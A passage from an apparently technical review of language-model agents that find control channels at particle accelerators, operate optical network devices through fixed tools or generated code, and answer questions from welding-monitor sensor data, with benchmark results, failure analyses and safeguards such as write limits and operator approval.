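The methods above all work with the names or positions of channels. An ontology instead records what each device is and how it relates to others, in statements such as "a quadrupole is a kind of magnet" or "this magnet has this setpoint". A program can then answer questions by following these relationships. The standard language for such questions is SPARQL, which does for networks of statements roughly what SQL does for tables. A simplified query for the setpoints of all magnets looks like this:

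```sparql
SELECT ?channel WHERE {
  ?device a/rdfs:subClassOf* :Magnet .
  ?device :hasSetpoint ?channel .
}
```

The first condition selects every magnet, including subtypes such as quadrupoles, which focus the beam, and correctors, which steer it. The second finds each device's setpoint. The language model only translates the operator's request into such a query, and the database does the search. An engineer can see how the agent interpreted "all magnets" more easily from the query than from a list of 200 cryptic names.

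Hellert and colleagues mapped one short section of the ALS and one of CEBAF, an accelerator in Virginia, to the same ontology. Although the two laboratories name their equipment differently, the same query template returned the right channels at both. The team wanted to show that the approach is feasible and didn't measure its accuracy over a large set of requests. Each laboratory still has to map its own names to the shared vocabulary, which is also the step that takes the most work with the common device description formats covered in a later section.

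### Before and after at the Advanced Light Source

The ALS team first tried the approach that required the least work. The facility already had a searchable database of channels, and language models are good at writing database queries, so the team gave a ReAct agent tools to search channel names by pattern and filter them by description.

This works if either the names or the descriptions are reliable. At the ALS, the names followed different conventions in different subsystems, and the descriptions were sparse and often outdated, so the agent sent many broad, overlapping queries and tried to work out from the results what the names meant. One request cost about a dollar and took 10 to 20 seconds. The answers were often reasonable, but the team considered the system too slow, expensive and fragile for the control room.

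For the second version, the team exported a mapping that physicists had already made for the MATLAB Middle Layer and gave it to the agent in place of the raw database. Staff at many X-ray sources use this software to write accelerator programs without raw channel names. At the ALS, the mapping organizes about 10,000 important channels by system, device family and field, in the same way for all six parts of the accelerator.

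A request now goes through three stages. First, software splits the request into parts and detects which area of the machine each part concerns. It then builds an agent for each part, with worked examples from that area only, so an agent looking for position monitors in the storage ring gets different examples from one looking for magnets in the booster. These agents run in parallel. Each has seven tools, which list the systems, the families within a system, the fields of a family, and so on down to the channel names, but it cannot write its own database queries. Finally, software combines the results.

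Fifteen accelerator physicists helped write 104 test requests. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the new version averaged 93% accuracy, answered in seconds, and cost a small fraction of what the old one did.

The second agent clearly cost less and ran faster, but the study gives no accuracy score for the first version, so it is unclear whether accuracy improved. The team also introduced a cleaner database, narrower tools, selected examples and parallel searches together, and any of these could have helped. The second agent's task was also easier in one respect, because it searched only 10,000 channels, about 4% of the total. It cannot find channels outside the Middle Layer, such as those for obscure temperature sensors.

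The experiment by Wu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well models find channels at the ALS without any mapping. For each of 101 expert requests, they showed 27 models the other 100 with their correct channels and asked for the channel names for the remaining one. The models had no search tools and could not reason at length before answering. GPT-5 did best, with 42.6% of answers exactly right, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 37.6%, and the other models with published scores got between 29.7% and 41.6%.

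In an easier version, the prompt also contained the pieces of the correct name, such as `SR04C`, `SHD2` and `AM00`, in alphabetical order. The model only had to choose and join them. Haiku's score rose to 70.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 87.1%.

Haiku scored 38% when guessing at the ALS and 93% when searching the curated layer. The two tests differed in their requests, scoring and permitted reasoning, so the 55-point difference doesn't measure the mapping's contribution exactly. But it is about four times the gap between the best and worst models that Wu and colleagues compared without hints. A good description of the machine appears to matter far more for finding channels than the choice of model.

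### Real channels that are the wrong ones

Most of these methods check the model's answer against a list of real channels before passing it on, and a tree prevents the model from inventing a name at all. These safeguards are better than free guessing, but they only ensure that the channel exists. If an operator asks about the third focusing magnet and the agent returns a channel for the fourth, or for a defocusing magnet with the same number, the answer still counts as valid. Wu and colleagues warn that a confident wrong answer can direct monitoring, alarms or control to the wrong signal.

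A tree can make such a mistake harder to undo. If the model chooses "vacuum" instead of "magnets" at the top level, every later level offers only vacuum equipment. The agent must then pick a wrong channel unless the harness lets it go back or return nothing. With six levels and a 98% chance of choosing correctly at each, the chance of reaching the right channel is $0.98^6$, about 89%. The DESY agent takes more steps on average, but it can inspect a list, find nothing suitable and try another device.

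The published tests don't support ranking the methods by score, and the table shows why. Its last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the requests were a random sample of what operators ask.

| Facility | Kind of mapping | Model | Requests | Correct | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Santa Barbara, sample run | Dictionary | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 27 | 74–97% |
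| DESY | Search of systematic names | gpt-oss-120b | 60 | 58 | 89–99% |
| ALS | Curated layer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 104 | about 97 | 86–97% |

The ranges overlap, so the differences could be chance. The facilities also differ in size, quality of channel names and difficulty of requests, and each team wrote its own test. A fair comparison would require building several mappings of the same machine and testing them with the same requests and model. These results are better evidence that each facility found a workable method for its own data than that one method is better than another.

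The consequences of a 7% error rate also depend on how the channel is used. An operator who asks for a plot of the beam current will probably notice if the plot shows something else. If errors were independent, an automatic procedure that looks up five channels would get all five right about 70% of the time ($0.93^5$).

### An experiment from one request

The ALS uses its channel finder inside a larger agent called the Accelerator Assistant, which is built on the Osprey framework. According to *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), an agent that decides everything step by step, as a ReAct agent does, can lose track of the goal on a long task or overlook that one step depends on another, and a person has few natural opportunities to stop it. Osprey's agent therefore writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. An operator can approve the plan, edit it or reject individual steps.

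Before planning, the model also classifies each available tool as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the planner's prompt includes only the relevant ones. This keeps the prompt from growing as the laboratory adds tools.

Hellert and colleagues tested the Assistant on an experiment with the ring's undulators. An undulator has two rows of magnets with alternating poles, one above the beam and one below, which make the electrons wiggle and emit intense X-rays. Operators adjust the X-rays by changing the gap between the rows, but this also disturbs the beam. The user wanted to know whether the beam's height depended on the gap, and whether it differed between opening and closing the gap, an effect known as hysteresis.

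The Assistant was asked to find the smallest and largest gap of each device over the last three days, then move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back. The scan was to cover 30 points across the range, with a 5-second wait after each new setpoint and five beam measurements at each point, taken at five a second.

The agent's plan divided the work into six stages:

1. A small model converted "the last three days" into exact dates.
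2. The channel finder turned "ID gap" (ID stands for insertion device, the general term for such magnets) and "beam size" into channel names.
3. The archive returned the recorded gaps.
4. A generated program calculated each device's range.
5. A second program moved the magnets and measured the beam.
6. A third drew the plots.

The Assistant writes these programs in three steps because the team found that writing them in a single attempt could produce fragile and overcomplicated code. The model first describes what the program should do, then defines the format of its results, and then writes the code. Software analyzes the code automatically, and an operator can review it. The code runs in an isolated environment that can only read from the machine unless someone has enabled writing. At the ALS, every write to the control system requires an operator's approval.

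An operator can't catch a wrong channel from the plan alone, because the agent writes the plan before it searches for channels. The channel names appear later, in the program that will move the magnets, and the operator must recognize a mistaken name there. Readable names and descriptions would help the operator do this as much as they help the model. The search is a ReAct loop inside the fixed plan, which is a reasonable place for one because a mistake while reading a database wastes a few seconds and moves no magnets.

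The experiment worked, and the plots showed no significant hysteresis. If the magnets stopped at 30 points in each direction, the measurement took at least six minutes per device, and the whole sequence took about an hour. Hellert and colleagues estimate that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which they call an improvement of two orders of magnitude. The earlier Osprey paper estimates that an expert would need a couple of hours. Going from two hours to three minutes would be a 40-fold reduction, which is still large, but neither paper describes a timed comparison.

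The success also depended on the user, who knew how long to wait for the magnets to settle (5 seconds) and how many measurements to take. An agent given only the question about hysteresis would have had to choose these values itself. One successful experiment, however complex, also can't show how often such experiments fail.

### Limits on what an agent can change

Osprey has since spread to eight US Department of Energy accelerator facilities, according to *The Multi Office Particle Accelerator Team*, a Berkeley Lab announcement in ATAP News. Hellert, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Status of Osprey* that the ITER fusion experiment and the Extremely Large Telescope are applying the same design.

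*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account from another site, the Advanced Photon Source. The accelerator there has a few million channels, at least ten times as many as the ALS. The facility's version of Osprey uses a general coding agent, which accesses the control system, the archive and the operating records through MCP servers.

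At the accelerator, the agent mostly reads data. In one case, it searched two years of archived data to count how often each beam position monitor's electronics had stopped responding. It separated brief glitches from real faults and identified the worst units for repair. An expert checked the procedure, and the team saved it so that operators can rerun it with a one-sentence request.

In another case, the beam was oscillating at 60 Hz, the frequency of the US electricity grid. The agent triggered a fast recording of the magnets' power supplies, whose signals change too quickly for continuous archiving, and looked for that frequency in the data. It found a pattern shared across one family of magnets, and one power supply with a much stronger signal at 60 Hz than the others. The facility then scheduled that supply for inspection. Such work still depends on finding the right channels, but instead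 of losing the beam, a mistake produces a wrong report that people can check.

Osprey checks each of the agent's write commands against a list of permitted channels and the limits for each channel. The facility currently allows the agent to write only during well-defined measurements. To measure the spread of the electron beam in the injector, for example, the agent selects the settings and starts an existing routine, which then varies the magnets. In the ALS experiment, the model had more freedom because it wrote the program that moved the undulators. Where a validated routine is available, Du and colleagues consider it the more robust choice.

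A permitted-channel list and a value limit prevent different errors. Suppose the agent may change 20 steering magnets by up to 2 amperes each. If it confuses a steering magnet with a radio-frequency control, the list blocks the command. If it requests a 50-ampere change, the limit blocks it. If it changes magnet 7 by 1 ampere when the operator meant magnet 8, both checks allow it. The limits reduce the damage from a wrong channel, but only a better mapping, an attentive operator or a later check of the beam would reveal the mistake.

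Du and colleagues argue that such limits belong outside the model, because an agent may misread or misapply an instruction in its prompt to avoid a channel. They recommend an EPICS gateway, a program between the agent's computer and the control system that lets the agent read a chosen set of channels and write to only a few. All the agent's traffic passes through the gateway, so changing the agent's code cannot remove the restriction.

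Osprey doesn't yet settle conflicts between agents that try to adjust the same accelerator subsystem. The laboratory's X-ray instruments mostly avoid this problem because each can have a queue that runs one operation at a time, but no single queue controls the whole accelerator. Two agents could each make a permitted change within its limits and together disturb the beam. Du and colleagues report that this hasn't been a practical problem with so little write access, but they expect to need a solution as that access grows.

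### Who keeps the mapping up to date

Accelerators change constantly, so someone has to keep the mapping up to date. In the Cosylab tree, adding another vacuum gauge controller takes one line, because the software copies the structure of the existing ones. A new type of device needs new descriptions, and a new subsystem needs a new branch. At Santa Barbara, engineers maintain descriptions for only 58 entries, which expand into the whole dictionary. Osprey's *How to Use the Channel Finder* describes a program that converts an exported copy of the Middle Layer into the agent's database. Reusing the Middle Layer makes sense because accelerator physicists already maintain it for their own programs, but the agent's database is only as current as the last export.

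An outdated mapping causes different problems depending on what has changed:

- If engineers add a sensor and nobody lists it, the agent can't find it and may settle for a similar one.
- If they remove a channel, its name may remain in the database and pass the check for real names, since that check uses the database and not the machine. The attempt to read it then fails with an error, which at least is visible.
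- If they move a sensor to another magnet or change its unit without renaming the channel, the agent gets a plausible value for the wrong thing, and no automatic check described here would notice.

The DESY system avoids some of this by checking each address it assembles against the control system. This detects channels that no longer exist, but not outdated descriptions.

Osprey's developers advise rerunning the test requests after every database update. This catches edits that make old requests fail, but it won't catch a moved sensor if the answer key still contains the old channel, because the agent's answer will match the key. Someone who knows the machine, not just the database, therefore needs to maintain the key.

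As future work, Hellert and colleagues suggest using the agent's failures to repair the mapping. When operators correct a wrong channel, the software could record the ambiguous name or missing description and propose an edit for the maintainers to review. This process might have helped at the ALS, where the outdated descriptions that caused the first channel finder to fail had gone uncorrected for years, but it relies on operators noticing the wrong channel.

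## Controlling optical network devices with fixed tools or generated code

The accelerator agent moved magnets by running a program that the model had written. An agent can instead choose among tools that engineers have prepared and tested. *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on equipment for optical networks, which carry data as light through glass fiber.

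The AgentOptics agent has 64 MCP tools for eight devices from several manufacturers. Twenty-six are for an optical spectrum analyzer, which measures how much light arrives at each wavelength. Ten control a ROADM, a switch that amplifies light and routes each wavelength separately, and six control a transceiver that sends and receives data at 400 gigabits per second. The rest are for a transmitter that sends radio signals over fiber, two optical switches, and a pair of instruments that measure and adjust the light's polarization. Without such an agent, an engineer usually reads each manufacturer's manual and writes a separate control script for each device.

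### From a sentence to a device command

One task in the study is to set the transceiver's port `cfp2-opt-1-1` to an output power of −5 dBm. This unit expresses power on a logarithmic scale relative to one milliwatt, so a value of $x$ dBm corresponds to

$$P = 10^{x/10}\ \text{mW}$$

and −5 dBm is about 0.32 mW.

The model picks the tool that sets the output power and fills in the port and the power value. The transceiver's MCP server checks these arguments and then runs code that engineers have tested on the device. That code opens the connection, translates the call into the manufacturer's command and returns the device's response or an error.

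With fixed tools, the model never writes the connection code or the device's own commands, so it can't get them wrong. It can still choose the wrong port, power or tool. A model that generates code must make the same choices and also write code for everything the server would otherwise do.

### What the benchmark found

Wang and colleagues started with 30 basic tasks, ten each with one, two and three actions, and expanded them into 410 variants. In 150 variants the request is paraphrased, and another 150 add an irrelevant remark, such as one about a curled corner on the bench mat. Another 50 combine two steps in one instruction, 30 give the speaker a role, such as a service provider, and 30 contain a missing or impossible value. The team ran every variant once per model on real hardware. A run counted as a success only if the agent used the right tools in the right order with the right arguments,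 and the device behaved as it did under scripts the team had validated by hand.

The four online models, from the GPT and Claude families, succeeded on 98.1% to 99.3% of the tasks, failing three to eight each. Five smaller models on the laboratory's own server did worse. Three versions of Google's Gemma scored between 79.8% and 84.4%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 7.1%. All nine had the same tools and descriptions, so a good description of the machine is not enough to make a weak model reliable.

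These percentages are less certain than you might expect from 410 tasks. A model that gets one basic task wrong may also fail many of its variants, and a single run doesn't show whether the model would succeed again.

Generated code did much worse, although the paper gives two figures for its best result, 55% in the abstract and 50% in the introduction. The results by task length explain the difference:

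| Method | One action (160 tasks) | Two actions (150) | Three actions (100) | All (410) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Code, fine-tuned CodeLlama | 71.3% | 55.3% | 8.0% | 50.0% |

The 55% applies only to two-action tasks. Over the whole benchmark, the generated code succeeded on 205 of 410 tasks, exactly half.

CodeLlama is a small model with seven billion parameters that the team had further trained on pairs of requests and control code for these devices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable but had no such training. When it wrote code from the manufacturers' manuals or from reference code for each device, its success rate was at most 20% at any task length. It failed three tasks in total when it used tools.

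### Why the generated code failed

Most of the failed scripts contained ordinary programming errors. They imported nonexistent libraries (such as `lab_api`), called functions that the device's library lacks, or had Python syntax errors. One script for the −5 dBm task stopped with an error because the transceiver object had no attribute `set_output_power`.

A programmer or a coding agent would read that message, look up the right name and run the script again. But Wang and colleagues describe no second attempt for the generated code. They ran each script in a clean environment and recorded its output and errors for evaluation. The tool agent ran in a loop and received the result of each call, so it could respond to an error. The benchmark compared tools with feedback against code without feedback, so it can't show how much of the gap between 99% and 20% is due to the tools themselves.

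How well the functions are described probably matters too. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks, using the same functions in two forms. The models either made ordinary tool calls or wrote a Python script using stubs, which are short function headers that give each argument's name and type. A script that crashed counted as a failure, with no second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86.4% right with tool calls and 87.7% with code. The model can therefore write working calls at the first attempt if it has a clear list of functions, which suggests that the manuals and reference code in the optical study were a poor substitute for such a list.

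Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with tool calls. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 percentage points because they wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made their longer scripts fail. However, the functions in this test only recorded their arguments and did not control any devices. When one call depended on the result of another, the model had to work out the intermediate value itself. A model can calculate the area of a square this way, but not a temperature or a light level, so the test provides no evidence about scripts that must react to a sensor.

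Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, let scripts receive real return values and allowed the model up to three executions per task. The test used 42 simulated tools for office and software work, such as billing, calendars and log files. Writing code raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 85.7% to 99.2% and Nemotron-3-Nano's from 36.1% to 55.5%. Gemma-4-26B's rate rose by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. All three models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens when writing code.

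Rai then removed the return-value descriptions from the stubs. Gemma's success rate fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, while Qwen's barely changed. Generated code is especially sensitive to this omission because the model must write the instructions for handling a result before seeing it, whereas with a tool call it can see the result first. If `read_spectrum` returns a list of pairs and the script is written for two separate lists, the script crashes or, worse, plots power as wavelength.

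### Wrong calls that pass every check

The 30 tasks with a missing or impossible value were the hardest for the online models, which succeeded on 76.7% to 93.3% of them. The model that scored 76.7% failed seven of these tasks. No online model failed more than eight tasks in the whole benchmark, so nearly all of its failures were on these tasks. A model could fail all 30 and still score almost 93% overall.

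Schema checks can catch many bad requests of this kind. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a typical check, which rejects a call if a required argument is missing, has the wrong type or falls outside a list of permitted options. The model can then repair the call, and the software checks it again. This check would stop a request to change the transceiver's power if the power value were missing. But it would accept −100 dBm, one of the impossible values in the optical benchmark, because −100 is a number. To reject such values, the schema or the tool's own code must also include the permitted range.

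A range check could also catch unit errors. In one AgentOptics demonstration, the operator gives the switch's frequencies in gigahertz but the transceiver's frequency in megahertz, 193,500,000. If someone typed the gigahertz figure, 193,500, out of habit, the transceiver's frequency would be a thousand times too low, and the check would reject it.

When a required value is missing, the model should ask the operator for it, but rejecting the incomplete call doesn't guarantee that it will. Wang and colleagues observed that a model without a required value sometimes called a different tool, such as one that reads a setting instead of changing it. Reading needs no power value, so this call passes the check but doesn't make the change the operator requested. A model could also invent a plausible value, such as −5, and the schema check can't detect whether it came from the operator or the model.

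Some agents skipped steps, such as the third action in a three-part request. A schema check can't detect this because it examines only the calls the model makes. The harness would need a list of the requested actions to compare with the trace.

The hardest mistakes to catch are valid calls to the wrong endpoint. An operator asked the agent to set the spectrum analyzer's start wavelength to 1545 nm, and the agent called `osa_set_center_wavelength` instead of `osa_set_start_wavelength`. 1545 nm is a sensible value for either tool. If the analyzer had been measuring from 1540 to 1560 nm, the correct call would have narrowed the window to 1545 to 1560 nm. Moving the center to 1545 nm while keeping the width would have given 1535 to 1555 nm, so any signal between 1555 and 1560 nm would have disappeared from the plot. The device executed the call correctly, and nothing in its reply indicates an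 error.

As with the accelerator's channels, the software can check that the tool accepts the call, but not that the call is the one the operator intended. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) emphasizes that the model sees only a tool's name, schema and description, not the code behind them. The model can therefore confuse two tools with similar names and thin descriptions, and a description that doesn't match the code can mislead it even if it follows the description closely.

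Reading the start wavelength after the change would reveal the mistake, since the analyzer would return 1535 nm. Better still, engineers could replace the separate tools with one that requires both ends of the window and returns the window the analyzer is using. The model would then have fewer similar tools to confuse, and the operator could see the result immediately.

Generated code can contain the same kind of mistake. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a script that moves a motor to +10 instead of −10, which looks almost identical to the correct script and runs without an error. The team at Brookhaven National Laboratory built a simulator of an X-ray instrument that runs such scripts and logs every change to a motor or temperature. They tested more than 30 models by comparing each script's log with that of a correct script, and the best models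 came close to human performance. Researchers can also run a script in the simulator before using the real instrument. But a new experiment has no correct script for comparison, so somebody must still check the log for errors such as a motor moving the wrong way.

### What the extra turns cost

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task took 12.4 seconds with tools and 8.2 seconds with generated code. Tools are slower because the model usually needs another turn after each result, while a script can make all its calls after one reply. This speed matters little if most scripts fail. At a 20% success rate, rerunning the code until it worked would take about 41 seconds on average, even if attempts were independent and the operator recognized each failure immediately.

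Each task with Sonnet cost about 15 cents, enough for up to 50,000 input tokens at the study's price of $3 per million. Tool descriptions and earlier results probably make up much of this, since the client resends them on each turn. GPT-4o mini was about as reliable and cost only 0.4 cents per task, so for simple device commands the choice of model affected cost far more than it affected the success rate.

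The difference in time grows with repetitive work. In another AgentOptics demonstration, the agent had to find the best bias voltage for the radio-over-fiber transmitter. The task was to try 16 voltages, from −1.5 to 0 V in steps of 0.1 V, and measure the signal with three types of modulation at each, for a total of 48 measurements. At one call per turn and three seconds per turn, the model's turns alone would take more than three minutes. A script with two nested loops would need about six seconds of model time, including a final turn to report the result. Requesting several calls in one turn would narrow the gap, but each voltage change would still have to come before its measurements.

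### A fast loop inside a single tool

Some tasks are too fast for a language model to control each step. Vibration and temperature changes alter the polarization of light in a fiber (the direction in which its electric field oscillates), but some quantum links and sensors need constant polarization. Wang and colleagues connected a polarimeter, which measures polarization, and a controller that squeezes the fiber at four points with small piezoelectric actuators. Each actuator accepts 0 to 5 V in steps of 1.22 mV.

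The operator asked the agent to set the polarimeter to 1090 nm, read the polarization, stabilize it at an azimuth of −47° and an ellipticity of 8° to within 0.5°, and verify the result. Azimuth and ellipticity are the two angles that describe a state of polarization. The agent called four tools, one for each part of the request.

A conventional gradient descent routine inside the third tool did all the fast control. The routine nudges each actuator up and down, measures the error both times and moves in the direction that reduces it most. The polarization started at an azimuth of 39.33° and an ellipticity of −1.05°, and reached the target after 12 rounds of 0.23 seconds each, less than three seconds in total. During the run, someone disturbed the fiber by hand, which twice shifted the polarization by more than 40°, and the routine recovered both times.

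If the model had chosen each movement itself, it would have needed eight trial movements per round for the four actuators, or 96 in all. At three seconds each, these would have taken almost five minutes, during which the fiber could have drifted again.

The operator asked the model to set the polarimeter's wavelength before the first reading and to take a second reading after the correction, although the study credits the model with working out these steps itself. The model only had to recognize the two devices, extract the numbers and pass them to the right arguments. That is useful to an operator who doesn't know the controller's software, but the demonstration is better evidence for the gradient descent routine than for the model's ability to control polarization. The second reading is a sensible final check because the polarimeter measures the light rather than the voltages that the controller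 received.

Adding a channel to a working link left more decisions to the model. The operator described the route and asked the agent to find the transmitter power that gave the fewest bit errors, without changing any amplifier gain or disturbing the existing channels. The agent started at −10 dBm, raised the power in steps of 2 dB and read the error rate after each change until the received power reached its limit. It devised this procedure itself, using basic tools. A fixed range in a schema could not have enforced the operator's limits, because the safe transmitter power depends on the rest of the link.

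### When generated code is the better choice

AgentOptics has a tool for reading the full spectrum, but the agent didn't use it in the demonstration of setting up a link. The tool returns a long list of numbers that would have used too many of the model's tokens, so the team measured the spectrum outside the agent. A script could have fetched the same numbers, found the peaks and returned only those to the model.

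A model can control a device through generated code without having direct access to it. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model writes one program that calls MCP tools as functions. An isolated environment runs the program and returns only the final result. Each call can still go through the server's checks, and the program can't use a command that no tool provides. This arrangement combines the tested device code of fixed tools with the loops and calculations of a script. The optical benchmark didn't include it, though it would have been a fairer test of generated code.

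One disadvantage of a script is that it can make many mistakes before the model or an operator sees any result. For example, a loop that sets the center wavelength instead of the start wavelength repeats the error at every step. The model must also anticipate what will happen. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, tested this with simulated robot arms on tasks such as pouring, stacking and folding. Two models controlled the arms with the same tools, each of which carries out a complete movement. The models succeeded in 56% of episodes when they decided what to do after each movement, and in 24% when they wrote the whole program in advance and it ran without them. The test had only 50 episodes per method, and half of the difference came from one task, swapping blocks. But having to anticipate is a plausible explanation for the difference, since a robot that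 drops a block needs a different next step.

Other robot studies favor code more often than tool calls. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that act on the physical world, found few direct comparisons. In one, with 700 simulated tasks and equal limits on model calls, an agent that wrote code in short pieces succeeded 71.7% of the time, and one that made tool calls succeeded 63.1% of the time. On the tasks that both solved, the code agent cost less than half as much. In another, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 40 of 60 tasks with code and 21 with tool calls, although the two versions also used different harnesses. A third study found that most large models did better with tool calls, but it judged the planned actions without running them on a realistic robot. These findings are compatible with the poor results of programs written entirely in advance,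 because an agent that writes code in short pieces can inspect the results of each piece before writing the next.

A script is faster and cheaper for a fixed voltage sweep, where the next step doesn't depend on judgment. Returning to the model after each reading makes more sense when the agent must interpret the readings, as in a search for an unexpected fault.

Code is also the only option when no tool exists. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers who used ChatGPT to write control scripts for an electrical measuring unit and a motorized stage. They combined the two devices into a camera with a single light sensor. Common software libraries support the measuring unit, but the stage uses a more specialized protocol. The researchers asked for the code in small parts and tested each part on the hardware before continuing.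 They considered this early feedback a key factor. The scripts in the optical benchmark did not have it.

### Turning working code into tools

Engineers can keep a working script as a tool so that later agents don't have to write it again. Wang and colleagues used a language model to convert old control code for their spectrum analyzer into MCP tools, then checked the resulting server on the real instrument. Many laboratories have years of such scripts, so this could save much of the work of adding a device. However, the demonstration covers only one instrument, and the starting code already worked.

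Ge and colleagues let a programming agent write tools from scratch. Their general pouring tool did not work well enough for pouring balls into a vase, so the agent developed a special one on separate practice runs. The team froze this tool before the evaluation, and the model that controlled the robot could use it but not alter it during a run.

This division of work puts the uncertain step, writing code, before the machine is in use, when engineers can test the code without time pressure. But a mistake in a tool lasts longer than a mistake in a single script, and a test that only checks whether the tool runs won't find a wrong unit in its description. Engineers also need to test the description, for example by giving an agent requests in plain language and comparing the device's settings with those requests.

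Tools for operating networks also need to follow rules about who may change what. Gifre's *(CTTC) TeraFlowSDN Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* proposes MCP tools for the TeraFlowSDN network controller that would pass each request through the controller's existing authorization and validation. Wang and colleagues likewise expect operators to require access controls and audits before an agent may change a live network. They also warn that undoing a change can take more than restoring the old setting, because the right way to recover can depend on how the rest of the network is connected.

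## Wrong answers from correct sensor readings in a welding monitor

The optical agent changed the center wavelength instead of the start wavelength because it picked the wrong tool. An agent can also pick suitable tools, get correct readings and still give a wrong answer because it skips a reading, attaches one to the wrong item or misapplies the rule for combining them. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues at the University of Michigan and General Motors measured how often this happens when agents answer questions about a welding machine in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026).

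The machine is an ultrasonic metal welder. It clamps two pieces of metal together and vibrates at about 20,000 cycles per second, which joins them without melting. Manufacturers use it to connect parts of lithium-ion batteries. Tool wear and contamination on the metal surfaces are hard to see on a factory floor, so engineers infer them from sensor readings. The agents in this study only read recordings of past welds and gave advice; they couldn't change the welder's settings. A wrong answer would therefore cause harm only if someone acted on it, for example by leaving a worn tool in place.

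### The monitor and its ten tools

During each weld, which the study calls a cycle, the monitor records four signals for about a second: the power, the displacement of the vibrating part, the high-frequency sound waves in the metal and the sound from a microphone. Software splits each signal into 13 frequency levels and calculates 12 statistics per level, which gives 4 × 13 × 12 = 624 numbers. One small neural network uses these numbers to classify the tool as new, worn or damaged, and another uses them to classify the surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

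The agent has ten tools. Three search the data files, and `load_cycle` loads one weld into working memory. The other six read the loaded weld:

- `classify` returns the predicted condition and the classifier's confidence.
- `per_class_probabilities` returns the probability of every condition.
- `per_sensor_summary` returns averages for each sensor.
- `signal_slice` returns part of a raw signal.
- `top_features` returns the statistics that most distinguish the weld.
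- `calibration` returns information about how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

None of these six readers takes the cycle number as an argument, so they all act on the cycle that the agent loaded last. This makes the interface stateful, meaning that the result of a call depends on earlier calls. With a stateless interface, the agent would name the cycle each time, as in `classify(cycle=12810)`. The team kept the stateful design because its existing monitoring code worked that way. The design works well for a script that alternates between loading and reading, but a language model has to work out from the conversation which cycle is in memory.

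### How the grading isolates the agent's errors

The main test had six questions. Five were about the same eight cycles, listed in the prompt from 12798 to 12970, and one compared two cycles. Six models tried each question three times.

| Question | Correct answer | Correct attempts (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| How many cycles have a tool confidence below 0.99? | 0 | 18 |
| Which sensor differs most between two cycles? | Microphone | 17 |
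| Which cycle has the largest displacement signal? | 12915 | 15 |
| Which is the first cycle whose tool is not new? | 12891 | 14 |
| Which cycle is the most worn? | 12891 | 13 |
| Which cycle has the highest surface confidence? | 12798 | 13 |

The grading program runs the same classifiers on the same cycles, applies the rule in the question and compares the result with the agent's final line, so no person or second model has to judge the answer. If a classifier mistakes a new tool for a worn one, both the agent and the answer key get "worn", so the mistake can't make the agent's answer wrong. Any mismatch must come from how the agent collected or combined the values. The team also compared the valid readings in the audited runs with the values behind the answer key and found no differences.

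This method can't show whether an answer scored as correct is true of the weld. On conditions left out of training, the tool classifier was right 92.2% of the time and the surface classifier only 56.8%. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on the surface question and still mislead a technician.

The team also had to correct its test. An early version allowed only 15 turns and 25 tool calls, although some questions need up to 24 calls, so an agent could fail by running out of turns or calls. The displacement question didn't specify whether it meant the average or the maximum, and the grading program marked a reasonable interpretation wrong. The final version allowed 40 turns and 60 calls, and its system prompt contained no advice on strategy.

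### How the six models scored

All six models answered every baseline question about a single cycle correctly. Their scores on the batch questions ranged from 39% to 100%. The team also wrote nine versions of three of these questions, some short and some with long, distracting stories. The last four columns of the table are averages for the reworded questions.

| Model | Six questions (of 18) | Reworded questions (of 81) | Tool calls | Input tokens | Seconds | Cost |
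|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 | 21.0 | 75,608 | 24.2 | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 | 19.9 | 70,128 | 41.0 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 | 14.6 | 58,067 | 38.6 | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 69 | 15.8 | 39,756 | 28.3 | $0.05 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12 | 58 | 32.3 | 48,817 | 25.5 | $0.02 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7 | 44 | 17.8 | 22,506 | 12.3 | $0.05 |

A perfect score on 18 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%, even if the attempts were independent. The longer wordings didn't consistently lower the scores.

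Opus did worse than the much cheaper Haiku on the reworded questions, but all nine of its errors were on the question about the most worn cycle. Five of the eight cycles have a wear probability of almost exactly 1, and the prompt tells the agent to return the first one listed in a tie. Opus passed over the expected cycle because another cycle's probability was about 2.6 billionths higher. An engineer would call that a tie, but the model's stricter reading is defensible, so this question partly tests how an agent treats rounding.

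### Fifteen failures

To find out why answers were wrong, Ajenifujah and colleagues repeated four of the questions and logged every returned value. They left out the counting question, which had no failures, and the comparison of two cycles. Of the 72 attempts, 15 failed, 13 of them by the two GPT-4.1 models. The team replayed each failed trace and assigned it to one of three types:

- **Incomplete coverage (10 failures).** The agent never read the cycle that decided the answer.
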